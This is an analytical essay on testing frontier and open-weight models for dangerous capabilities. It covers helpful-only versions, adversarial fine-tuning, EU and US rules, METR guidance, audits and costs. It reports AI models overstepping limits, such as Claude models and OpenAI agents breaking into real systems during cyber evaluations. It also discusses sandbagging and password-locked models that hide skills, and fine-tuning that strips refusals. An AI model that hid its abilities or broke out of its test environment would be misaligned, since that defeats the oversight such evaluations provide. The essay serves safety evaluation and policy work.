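If DeepSeek can't show that margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. The company could still offer the model through its website, which it assesses separately. Approval for hosted use doesn't automatically allow publication of the weights (Exame, 2026).

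This design guards against the drift in the example above. Models A to D would have been at least L2, because each was stronger than any open-weight model before it, and DeepSeek would have had to check each one against its red lines. But L1 leaves a gap, because if another company had already published a model that crossed one of those red lines, DeepSeek could place a slightly weaker model in L1 and release it after ordinary safety tests.

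The tiers also depend on which version DeepSeek tests. It tests models with the service-level safeguards turned off, to approximate what someone who downloads the weights would have. 刘 reports that DeepSeek does this for every model it plans to publish, as does 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* for Beijing News. However, IT之家 lists it only among the conditions for L2.

The model can still refuse in such a test. The accounts by TechNode, Yicai, Beijing News, IT之家 and Exame don't mention removing refusals or fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the policy requires either. If it doesn't, DeepSeek could put a model in L1 because it refuses hazardous questions, even though a version without refusals would belong in L2 or L3.

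According to 赵, DeepSeek asks three questions before a release: what the model can do, whether it is willing to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. Willingness matters for loss of control, since a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so is less worrying than one with that tendency. It matters much less for misuse of open weights, because an attacker can train an unwilling model to comply, so a developer assessing that risk should assume the model is willing.

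DeepSeek also judges its own compliance. Its committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts. The company documents the safety margin internally. It acknowledges, in a passage quoted in the Bulgarian press report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. Without a numerical limit or a published margin, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek had applied the top tier strictly.

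However, DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessor, Concordia AI, to evaluate the systemic risks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia AI published its assessment on 25 November, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

Even basic reporting has been rare among Chinese developers. The Bulgarian report cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety-test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the 857 may be small or slightly altered versions that nobody would expect to have their own reports, so the share is a poor guide to how often the companies report on their most capable models.

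According to the same report, Alibaba and Tencent have taken another approach, releasing advanced models with reduced offensive cyber skills. How much this protects against misuse depends on how easily further training restores those skills, which testing the models as released can't show.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues are more explicit about modified models. They describe four kinds of actor who might misuse open weights. The tests in the last column are inferred from what each actor could do.

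| Actor | What they can do | Tests that would represent them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Use published jailbreaks and ready-made software without changing the weights | Jailbreaks on the released model, and tests of modified copies that others might share |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine | Removal of refusals and small-scale fine-tuning |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it | Task-specific fine-tuning, with tools and scaffolding |
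| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's | A large training effort with specialist data |

Because published weights reach all of these actors at once, the framework calls for developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could get from the model by fine-tuning it. It describes worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers imitate an attacker, as "a necessary step" for open-weight release. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed a less powerful attacker.

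The framework also sets lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't monitor users or withdraw access. That is reasonable, but a developer could count the effect of fine-tuning twice. Suppose a hosted model is too dangerous if it scores 70% on some test, and fine-tuning usually adds 15 points. The developer could apply a 55% limit to the open-weight model as released or a 70% limit to its fine-tuned version. Both rules would block the same models. But if the developer applied the 55% limit to the fine-tuned version, it would block a model that scored only 40% as released.

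Some reduction is still justified after a fine-tuned test, since nobody monitors what people do with open weights. The framework doesn't specify how large the reduction should be. Under it, developers should weigh the model's capability, the likely users and the conditions of use against society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore become acceptable if defences improved, a view Thinking Machines Lab also holds. But two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same results.

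After weighing these factors, a developer places the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights in the green zone, must restrict or stage the release in the yellow, and must suspend it in the red. A model qualifies for the green zone only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for versions that someone might create through malicious fine-tuning.

That condition is hard to reconcile with another part of the framework, which allows simplified evaluation for models well below the closed frontier. A simplified test of the released model alone can't show that fine-tuned versions are acceptable. The developer would have to fine-tune the model and test it, or show that a stronger, similar model stayed well below the threshold after fine-tuning.

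Z.ai's involvement is a reason for caution, because a company that publishes weights benefits from lenient rules. It would gain from lighter treatment of models below the frontier and from the framework's emphasis on marginal risk. But Z.ai has also endorsed fine-tuning tests and lower thresholds that would make its own releases slower and more expensive, which gives its endorsement some weight.

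The framework cites Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Because the model could be used for harm, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened its API, which lets other companies' software use the hosted model. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

This gave defenders and testers time with the model before its weights were released, which can't be undone. Tse and colleagues describe the release but don't mention whether anyone fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on hazardous tasks, or what finding would have kept its weights closed. Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals, so testing only the version users received would not have been enough.

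Hosting a model before releasing its weights can reveal jailbreaks and attempts at misuse, but little about what people could do by changing the weights. Thinking Machines Lab lists hosted fine-tuning as a possible stage before full publication. This stage would come closer to the conditions of an open release while still letting the company shut the service down, though an attacker might wait for the weights.

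### Audits with access to the weights

Outside auditors can properly check a developer's worst-case estimate only if they can modify the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute argues that testing a model's answers is useful but can't assess the risks from modification. It calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases" and recommends giving auditors full access to the model.

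The institute's researchers consider full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models. The other is filtering the training data to reduce the danger. An audit measures how much danger remains. The researchers describe their ratings as best guesses, and the institute helped develop the filtering method, so the ratings are informed opinion rather than independent evidence.

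In such an audit, the developer would give the auditor the weights before releasing them publicly. The auditor could then remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on hazardous tasks and record how much effort each step took. To estimate the marginal risk fairly, the auditor could do the same with the strongest existing open-weight model.

A company that intends to publish its weights has much less reason than a closed-model developer to object that sharing them with an auditor exposes its most valuable asset. The auditor still needs strong security, because the developer may decide not to publish and the fine-tuned version could be more dangerous than the original. The auditor also needs a lot of hardware. Just running the full-precision version of Inkling takes eight to sixteen advanced chips, depending on the type, and fine-tuning it would normally take more.

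"Early access" could mean a hosted account or a copy of the weights, so the term doesn't establish whether an outside tester could do this work. Developers would have to specify which they provided and whether the tester was allowed to fine-tune the model.

Once the weights are public, any group with enough computing power can audit the model without the developer's permission. This is an advantage of open models over closed ones, because an audit can expose a mistaken safety claim. But the model is already in circulation by then, so the finding can influence only later releases and the defences against that model.

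## What codes, laws and evaluators' guidance ask for

Whether a developer fine-tunes its model before release, or lets an auditor do so, depends mostly on documents that companies can choose to follow. The most detailed is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It comes close to requiring all three proposed tests but attaches a condition to each. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, lets developers choose which tests to run.

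Evaluators and companies have also written guidance. METR (2024) published guidelines on bringing out a model's full abilities in a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, described its members' methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

| Text | Helpful-only version | Task-specific fine-tuning | How easily training restores skills |
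|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluators get access to one "if it exists" | Required in effect if relevant attackers could do it; otherwise only an example | Required if the release decision relies on a safeguard; "fine-tuning attacks" are an example |
| California's SB 53 | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| METR's guidelines | Recommended in effect, since testers must fix refusals or correct for them | Recommends "at least basic finetuning", then training or better scaffolding for practice tasks | Omitted |
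| Frontier Model Forum's report | Good practice: "low-refusal models" | Optional: "potentially including additional fine-tuning" | Omitted, because the report doesn't cover tests of safeguards |

### The conditions in the EU code

In Appendix 3.4, companies that sign the code commit to giving their evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The appendix gives a helpful-only model, "if it exists", as an example. A company may therefore have to share a helpful-only model, but only if it has made one.

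Other commitments make this gap hard to exploit. The same appendix calls for enough engineering support to find and fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". In Appendix 3.2, signatories commit to minimising "the risk of under-elicitation". A company whose model refused most of the biology questions could hardly claim to have met these commitments if it just recorded the low score. It would need a helpful-only model or some other way to get answers. Signatories also agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models.

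Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning as an example, after the words "such as by", so signatories don't have to use it in every test. But they must match "the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario. If those actors could fine-tune the model on the hazardous task, testers have to get results as good as the actors could, which will usually mean fine-tuning it too.

That reasoning clearly covers open-weight models and hosted models that customers can fine-tune. For other hosted models, a company could argue that only someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them, and that its security prevents theft. Signatories also write their own risk scenarios, so each company is the first to decide which attackers are relevant.

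Appendix 3.3 covers the third test, in which signatories assess how well their safeguards work, "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". How thoroughly they do this depends on how much they rely on those safeguards to judge the risk acceptable.

Suppose two developers plan to publish their models' weights. The first argues that its model is safe because unlearning has suppressed the hazardous knowledge, so it has to test whether the unlearning holds. Testing only with jailbreaks would leave out fine-tuning, the most obvious attack on published weights. The second has removed its model's refusals, fine-tuned it on hazardous tasks and found that it still lacks the dangerous skill. Its safety argument doesn't rely on a safeguard, so measuring how easily training restores blocked skills would add little.

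The condition is therefore sensible. The code calls for techniques that are at least state of the art, which should rule out a token effort, but it sets no minimum for the number of such attacks or the amount of training in each. This leaves room for dispute, because safeguards that survive one attack often fail against a longer or slightly different one.

### Outside evaluators' access

Signatories also commit to having qualified outsiders test the model before release. In Appendix 3.5, they promise these evaluators adequate access, information and time on the same terms as internal teams. Under the code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their questions to the model or its answers.

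A company can go without outside evaluators if it looks for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It also doesn't need them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model already on the market before the code came out in July 2025, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference on a set of quick benchmarks.

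A more capable model could pass that comparison because it refuses questions. Suppose the reference model gets 50% on a biology benchmark, and the new model would get 65% if it answered everything. If the new model refuses a third of the questions and is equally accurate on the rest, it scores about 43% and looks safer. The code guards against this by also applying its elicitation rules to the quick benchmarks. An auditor would still need to check which version of the model produced the score.

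Under Measure 3.5 of the code, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories also have duties after release. They give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and, again only "if it exists", the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are again exempt.

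The company can provide this access through an online interface, on its own hardware, at the evaluator's premises or by publishing the weights. An evaluator with the weights can fine-tune the model, but one using an online interface can do so only if the company allows it. Appendix 3.4 mentions access to a model's internal activity and to gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights, but it doesn't explicitly give evaluators the right to fine-tune.

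*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least a helpful-only model with no external safeguards, and ideally good fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well. For open-weight models, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that auditors have full access.

The code also protects evaluators who work on a model after its release. The company can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they meet conditions such as not misusing user data and not endangering public safety. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless disclosing the findings would materially increase the risk. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its gpt-oss review, and this protection would not have changed that because the review took place before the model's release.

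### What legal force the code has since August 2026

The code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The article doesn't name any of the three tests. Companies can show that they meet this duty by following the code or by other suitable means.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled. It could use these powers to ask why a company trusts a low score and to have the model tested again.

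Even for a company that signs the code, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", as the code's opening section states. A company that hasn't signed still has the same duty. If it had tested only a model that refused the questions, it would have to persuade the Commission that this was state-of-the-art evaluation, and the code would be an obvious standard for comparison.

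The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is covered. The drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that level within a few years, and they want the Commission to narrow the definition. Otherwise, many companies whose models are far from the frontier could have to run the tests.

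The code may also influence companies and governments outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. CSET also thought the chapter might show which norms will shape expectations elsewhere.

### American laws and federal guidance

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law doesn't require them to test a helpful-only version, fine-tune the model or attack its safeguards. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar.

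California's law can make a company's voluntary promise enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to testing a version that refuses fewer than 1% of requests, California can penalise the company for testing one that refuses 20%. But the law gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise of "appropriate elicitation" is much harder to violate than a numerical limit. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

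Federal guidance is voluntary, so it can't by itself make a developer run any of the three tests. The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) through NIST, the national standards agency, which described its contents as voluntary best practices. The guidance could still have an indirect effect in California, where developers must explain how they incorporate national standards and industry best practice into their frameworks.

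### How METR's guidelines treat a failed test

METR's guidelines give more practical detail than any of the laws. Testers first give the model basic fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and work through tasks on its own. They then give it practice tasks, study its failures, and improve its training or scaffolding before running the final test on separate tasks.

METR treats a failure as "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's underlying skill and someone could easily fix it. Spurious failures include refusals, software faults, and runs in which the model does half the task and suggests that someone else finish it. Even when these failures first appear in the final test, testers have to fix the problem and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

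A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to correct such failures on the practice tasks, but those that remain in the final test count against the model. METR treats a third group as trade-offs, where a change that improves performance on one kind of task may worsen it on another.

Whether testers rerun refused tasks or count them as successes can change the result considerably. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, succeeds in 50, refuses in 20 and fails for lack of skill in 30. The raw score is 50%. If the testers count the refusals as successes, the score is 70%. If they rerun those 20 attempts and the model succeeds in half, the score is 60%.

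Counting refusals as successes is quick but will often overstate the danger. That could be an advantage in a rule, because a developer that thought a score of 70% was unfairly high could get a more accurate one by producing a version of the model that answers the questions. Under ordinary scoring, refusals lower the score, so the developer would have no reason to remove them.

METR designed its guidelines mainly for tests of autonomous work, and they don't cover tests of how easily training restores skills that a safeguard has blocked. METR had not yet run a full evaluation using the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

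### What the industry recommends and promises

The Frontier Model Forum lists using low-refusal models among its common good practices. It reasons that ordinary safety training hides capabilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. It adds that testers may fine-tune these models for the capabilities of concern. The list describes what the forum's members do, so it isn't binding, but it makes it harder for a leading company to dismiss helpful-only testing as impractical.

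The forum recommends matching the effort to what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve "given their resources and available alternatives". Taking alternatives into account could lower the standard considerably. If attackers can already get similar help from an open-weight model, they have little reason to spend money fine-tuning a new one. Testers who imitated them would put in little effort, and the new model's score would be low. That score would reflect a judgement about marginal risk, but readers would probably take it as a measure of what the model can do.

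The forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* also describes limiting the computing power or data available for fine-tuning, so that testers don't have to assume an attacker with unlimited resources. For safeguard tests, it describes prompt engineering as a main tool, but prompt engineering reveals little about how well a safeguard would survive retraining.

For models well below the frontier, the forum's members can often rely on comparisons with models they have already tested. According to the forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessments are most valuable for models near or beyond a dangerous capability threshold.

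OpenAI has made the clearest promises of any company about elicitation. These include aiming for a "negligible" refusal rate and committing to task-specific fine-tuning. In a 2025 survey, a former employee found no other leading company that had made the fine-tuning commitment.

OpenAI could weaken these promises, because it decides what counts as negligible and which adversary is relevant. It was also rewriting the framework in August 2026. If OpenAI promises less in the new version, a law that only requires a company to follow its own framework will require less too.

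Companies may also test more thoroughly than they promise. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 extra computation in cyber tests and scoring it over five tries in some tests on weapons. But companies can stop this extra testing without breaking any rule, because they never promised to do it.

### Naming a method or naming a result

A rule can specify a method, such as testing the model after fine-tuning it on the hazardous task, or a result, such as getting at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. The EU code mostly specifies results and gives methods as examples. Concordia AI and Z.ai specify a method for open-weight models, worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning, while DeepSeek's policy specifies turning off service-level safeguards.

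The best argument for requiring a specific method rather than a result is that outsiders can tell whether the company used it, for example whether it fine-tuned a model on hazardous tasks. To enforce a result, a regulator has to compare the company's efforts with those of a hypothetical attacker. The company chooses that attacker, estimates the attacker's budget and judges whether its own work is good enough. If testing is delaying a release, the company has an incentive to assume a weak attacker.

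A rule that names a method is also easier to plan for. A company that knows months ahead that it must produce a helpful-only version can save a suitable copy of the model during training and set aside computing power. Under a rule about results, it might learn only after testing that the regulator expected it to assume a stronger attacker.

But a company can follow a required method badly. It could fine-tune a strong model on demonstrations from a weaker one and truthfully report that it had done the required training. In experiments by Greenblatt's team, this kind of training often left much of the hidden skill unrecovered. Under a rule about results, the company would have failed if a realistic attacker could have drawn out more of the model's skill.

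A rule about results can also outlast particular techniques. If attackers find a cheaper method than fine-tuning, testers have to adopt it too, whereas lawmakers would need to amend a rule that mentioned only fine-tuning. A rule about results also avoids pointless work, such as building a helpful-only version of a model that already attempts every task, as GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's tests. The EU code allows for such cases, because its signatories recognise that alternative methods deserve consideration if a company can show they are at least as safe and more efficient.

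Regulators could combine the approaches by setting a result as the standard and naming tests that a company must run unless it can justify skipping them. A developer publishing weights would have to fine-tune the model on the hazardous task, or show from tests on a stronger, similar model that fine-tuning wouldn't bring the new one near the threshold. A developer of a hosted model would have to remove refusals or count them as successes. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about its model. The EU code doesn't go that far, because it lists methods as examples and doesn't require them by default.

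### How an auditor could check

If a rule names a method, the auditor first has to confirm which model the company tested. The company could record a fingerprint of each version's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The auditor could then check the tested version's refusal rate and general skill. For fine-tuning, the auditor would also check how many examples the company used, where they came from, and whether the score was still rising when training stopped. A run that stopped while the score was rising would technically comply with the rule but could leave much of the model's skill unmeasured.

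A rule about results requires more judgement. The company should describe the attacker's budget, expertise, data and tools before it sees any scores, so that it can't choose a weaker attacker after a worrying result. The auditor can read the test transcripts to see whether the model made genuine attempts.

Under the EU code, signatories send a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, before releasing a model. The report explains how they elicited the model's abilities and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". This comparison is close to the double reporting that Bowen and colleagues proposed. Signatories also have to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

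Five samples are too few to catch a moderate problem reliably. If refusals spoiled 10% of the runs, the chance that five random samples would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The auditor would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would learn more from each if it drew them only from failed runs, because a refusal could have lowered the score only in those runs.

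METR recommends a more demanding review, in which a third party reads the transcripts and checks that the testers have explained each failure. The reviewer also checks whether the testers made a reasonable effort to fix each problem on the practice tasks, except for new kinds of failure that first appear in the final test. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final test is a warning sign. So is a score that falls after the testers exclude or repeat runs, since they should do this only to correct errors that made the model look weaker.

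METR would also have testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then try to improve it. Suppose the company reports 55%, and a second team reaches 70% on the same final tasks with the budget and data of the assumed attacker. If the difference is larger than chance could explain, the company has not matched what that attacker could achieve. If the second team does no better, that is weaker evidence in the company's favour, because both teams may have missed the same method.

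The auditor can also give the company's testers a password-locked model, whose hidden skill the auditor already knows. If their usual procedure doesn't recover the skill, a low score from the same procedure on the real model deserves little trust.

Most of this work cannot be done from public documents. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' reports, including those for Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a checklist for reporting such tests. None of the reports gave full details of how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, or specified what result would have disproved the company's conclusion. Companies may have good reasons to keep some of those details from the public, but not from an auditor bound by confidentiality. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national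 security law requires them. Companies publish summaries when necessary.

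## What the requirements cost and when they should apply

A company can agree that testing fine-tuned and helpful-only models is informative and still object to paying for it. The tests require computing power, expert material and staff time, and the company has to keep the resulting models secure. Developers have published few figures on these costs.

### What each test uses

| Test | Computing | Expert material | Staff time | Security |
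|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | One extra training run | Harmful requests for training and checking the model | Measuring refusals and comparing general skill | Protecting one version |
| Task-specific fine-tuning | At least one training run for each skill | Worked solutions or gradable tasks for each skill | Specialists to prepare tasks and engineers to run the training | Protecting every version and its training material |
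| How easily training restores skills | Many runs, with varied attacks | Hazardous material for the attacks | Engineers to devise and adjust attacks | Protecting the altered versions and the record of what worked |

Retraining a finished model takes far less computing than repeating its post-training. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, puts such an attack at 1 to 1.83 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics chip. Teaching a standard open-weight model to follow instructions from scratch takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. The largest models would need much more in both cases. A tester also has to retrain the model more carefully than many attackers would, because the helpful-only version must keep its skills. Wallace and colleagues achieved this with gpt-oss but don't report how much computing that step took.

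Measuring how easily training restores a skill takes many runs because, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, a slight change in settings can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Trying five attacks with three settings each, and repeating every combination three times, would take 45 runs. The main attack by O'Brien's team would cost roughly $100 in computing per run on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. At that price, the 45 runs would cost about $4,500. For a model 100 times as large, they would cost about $450,000 if the cost rose in proportion to size.

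Expert material may be harder to get than computing power. Wallace and colleagues say that domain experts have to select the training data for hazardous skills carefully, but don't estimate the cost. But developers need experts to build the test whichever version of the model they use, so a fine-tuning requirement would add only the cost of the training material. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had biologists with PhDs write up more than 100 laboratory procedures, kept 52 of them, and had 12 experts answer the questions as a baseline.

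The best published figure for the cost of security comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that monitoring the company's models adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run them. A test that used $100,000 of computing would therefore need another $20,000 for monitoring. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays" from making its research environments more secure after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. However, OpenAI would have to pay for most of this even if it tested only released models, since it now monitors every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

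### Why one helpful-only model can serve many tests

A model that has stopped refusing can attempt questions about viruses, chemical weapons and software flaws without separate training for each. But making it more skilled takes a separate training run for each field, as it did with gpt-oss.

The difference in cost grows with the number of skills. Suppose a helpful-only version costs $100,000, and fine-tuning it on one hazardous skill costs another $300,000. For ten skills, the developer would still spend $100,000 on the helpful-only version, but $3 million on fine-tuning. It could save money by training one version on several skills at once, but that version might do worse on each skill than a specialised one. Training on only a few skills and assuming this will reveal the rest is riskier. When researchers trained AISI's sandbagging model Oak on other subjects, its hacking skill stayed hidden.

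Developers can reuse some of the work on later models. OpenAI used the same training mixture to remove refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini. Developers can also reuse a set of hazardous tasks until the models are too capable to learn anything from them.

Testing can also begin before all other work has finished. OpenAI ran its experiments on a near-final version of gpt-oss with abilities similar to the released model's. Starting early shortens the delay before release, but the developer has to confirm that its last changes didn't add dangerous capabilities.

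### The danger of making these versions

A thief can use a stolen helpful-only model immediately. How much danger this adds depends on what else the thief could have stolen. Someone who can steal the released model's weights can usually remove the refusals easily, so the helpful-only version saves them little work. It is more useful to a thief who lacks the skills to do that, and every additional copy must also be guarded. Losing a version fine-tuned on hazardous tasks is worse, since it may contain specialist training that the thief couldn't reproduce.

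If the developer is about to publish the weights, other people will soon make their own helpful-only versions. The test version then adds danger mainly if it leaks before the release or if the developer decides not to publish. A specialised version could remain more dangerous than anything in circulation for much longer.

Employees, contractors and outside testers might also misuse their access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. They consider misuse and leaks by evaluators unlikely, but recommend temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, and records of what everyone does.

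Such access can spread widely, as it did at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of flagged conversations, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts afterwards.

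That search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read the other 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights. These models had their biology classifiers turned off but were not helpful-only models, which would have been easier to misuse. A capability test needs far fewer people than a contractor platform, so a testing requirement would not by itself create exposure on this scale.

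The model can also cause harm during testing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. Anthropic had switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests, and an error in an outside partner's setup had left the models connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers four incidents, all in evaluations that the same partner had built.

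Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models while it wrote rules for its testing partners, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment must not be connected to the internet. Before a test, the partner should have the model try to escape the environment under close human supervision. The partner should also check that the tasks can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules. During the test, a monitor should alert a human and stop any run that goes outside the agreed limits. These steps make the first test with a new partner expensive, but the partner can reuse much of the setup.

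Details of the method also need protection. Charnock and colleagues warn that training data and records of successful ways around safeguards could help attackers if leaked. Deleting a fine-tuned model therefore removes only part of the hazard, because someone with the data and records could make another.

### What developers say about keeping or deleting them

OpenAI did not release its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss models, and Wallace and colleagues don't say whether it kept or deleted them. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It also blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but that effort covered the whole company, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of guarding a test version.

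Companies also give selected customers access to versions with weaker safeguards. According to The Next Web, OpenAI checks the identity and monitors the use of people in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, and since September 2026 has required a hardware security key for every individual account. These controls suit a hosted model, where the company can close an account, but they would not control a copy of the weights that had already left its servers.

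Neither Anthropic's post nor OpenAI's includes a rule for deleting versions made for testing. Deleting a version once its test is over is the safest choice, especially if it was trained on hazardous tasks. But outsiders may later want to repeat the test, and Charnock and colleagues point out that this requires lasting access to the same model. A developer could keep the version offline until the auditor has finished, then delete it and keep a secure record of how it was made, so that the next team could recreate it at some expense.

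### When high costs keep attackers out

If fine-tuning a very large model on one skill costs $1 million, a developer might argue that few attackers could afford it. This is partly right. A tester only has to match the resources of the attackers it is concerned about. A lone amateur can't pay for a million-dollar training run, so a smaller test would represent that person better.

The comparison fails when the weights are public, because the developer has to finish before the release date, while an attacker can wait years for cheaper chips and better methods. If the cost halved every year, the $1 million job would cost $125,000 after three years. The attacker also needs only one hazardous skill, while the developer may have to test many. One attacker can pay for the work and share the result, or several can split the cost. If 50 groups split the $125,000, each would pay $2,500.

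Developers do have some advantages over attackers. They know the model, already have the training systems, and can begin before anyone else has the weights. Attackers have to pay for their failed attempts and may struggle to find specialist data. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, so a company that releases a similar model can hardly claim a test of that size is unrealistic.

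A developer that relies on the cost of fine-tuning as a barrier to misuse should say how long it expects that barrier to last. A barrier that lasts three years may be enough for a hosted model that the company will retire in two years, provided nobody steals the weights, but it is a weak defence for an open-weight model that people will still have in ten years.

### Small developers and outside evaluators

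A test that costs $1 million is 0.5% of a $200 million development budget but 50% of a $2 million one. A general duty to fine-tune could therefore be crippling for small developers. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* suggests that companies unable to test task-specific versions could make smaller improvements to their testing in the meantime.

Exempting small developers would be a poor solution. Most cheap models are far from any capability threshold, but a small company could get near one by training an existing open-weight model on large amounts of specialist biology data. An exemption based on the model's score would cover the harmless models but not that one. If a small developer's model came close to the threshold, a government institute or a better-equipped evaluator could run the fine-tuning for the developer.

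Outside evaluators may have specialist tasks and people who know how to use them, but no computers large enough to train a leading model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could submit training examples through an online interface and fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where the weights would stay. The company might then see the examples, so an evaluator who wanted to keep them secret would need technical protection. Tools that keep both the model and the data private exist, but they aren't yet efficient enough for routine use on very large models.

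Testing a helpful-only model requires less access than fine-tuning, because the evaluator only has to send it questions and read the answers. Charnock and colleagues place this at the lowest of their three levels of access. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data belongs to the middle level, and designing a new way to score the training to the highest. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and low-risk models, the middle level for large gains in capability, and the highest when the gain is exceptional or the release decision depends on the result.

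Lack of time often limits evaluators more than lack of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, far short of the EU code's 20 business days. Even with three weeks, evaluators usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests, according to Charnock and colleagues. They are unlikely to fine-tune a model properly in one week. A longer period takes more of the company's staff time and may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators are testing an outdated version. Standard terms and a staff member assigned to help the evaluators would reduce the delay.

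### Fine-tuning only where it could change the decision

A requirement would cost much less if it applied only when the result could matter. Testing a helpful-only version first shows which models are close enough to a threshold for fine-tuning to push them over it. The rule is:

fine-tune if threshold − plausible gain ≤ helpful-only score < threshold

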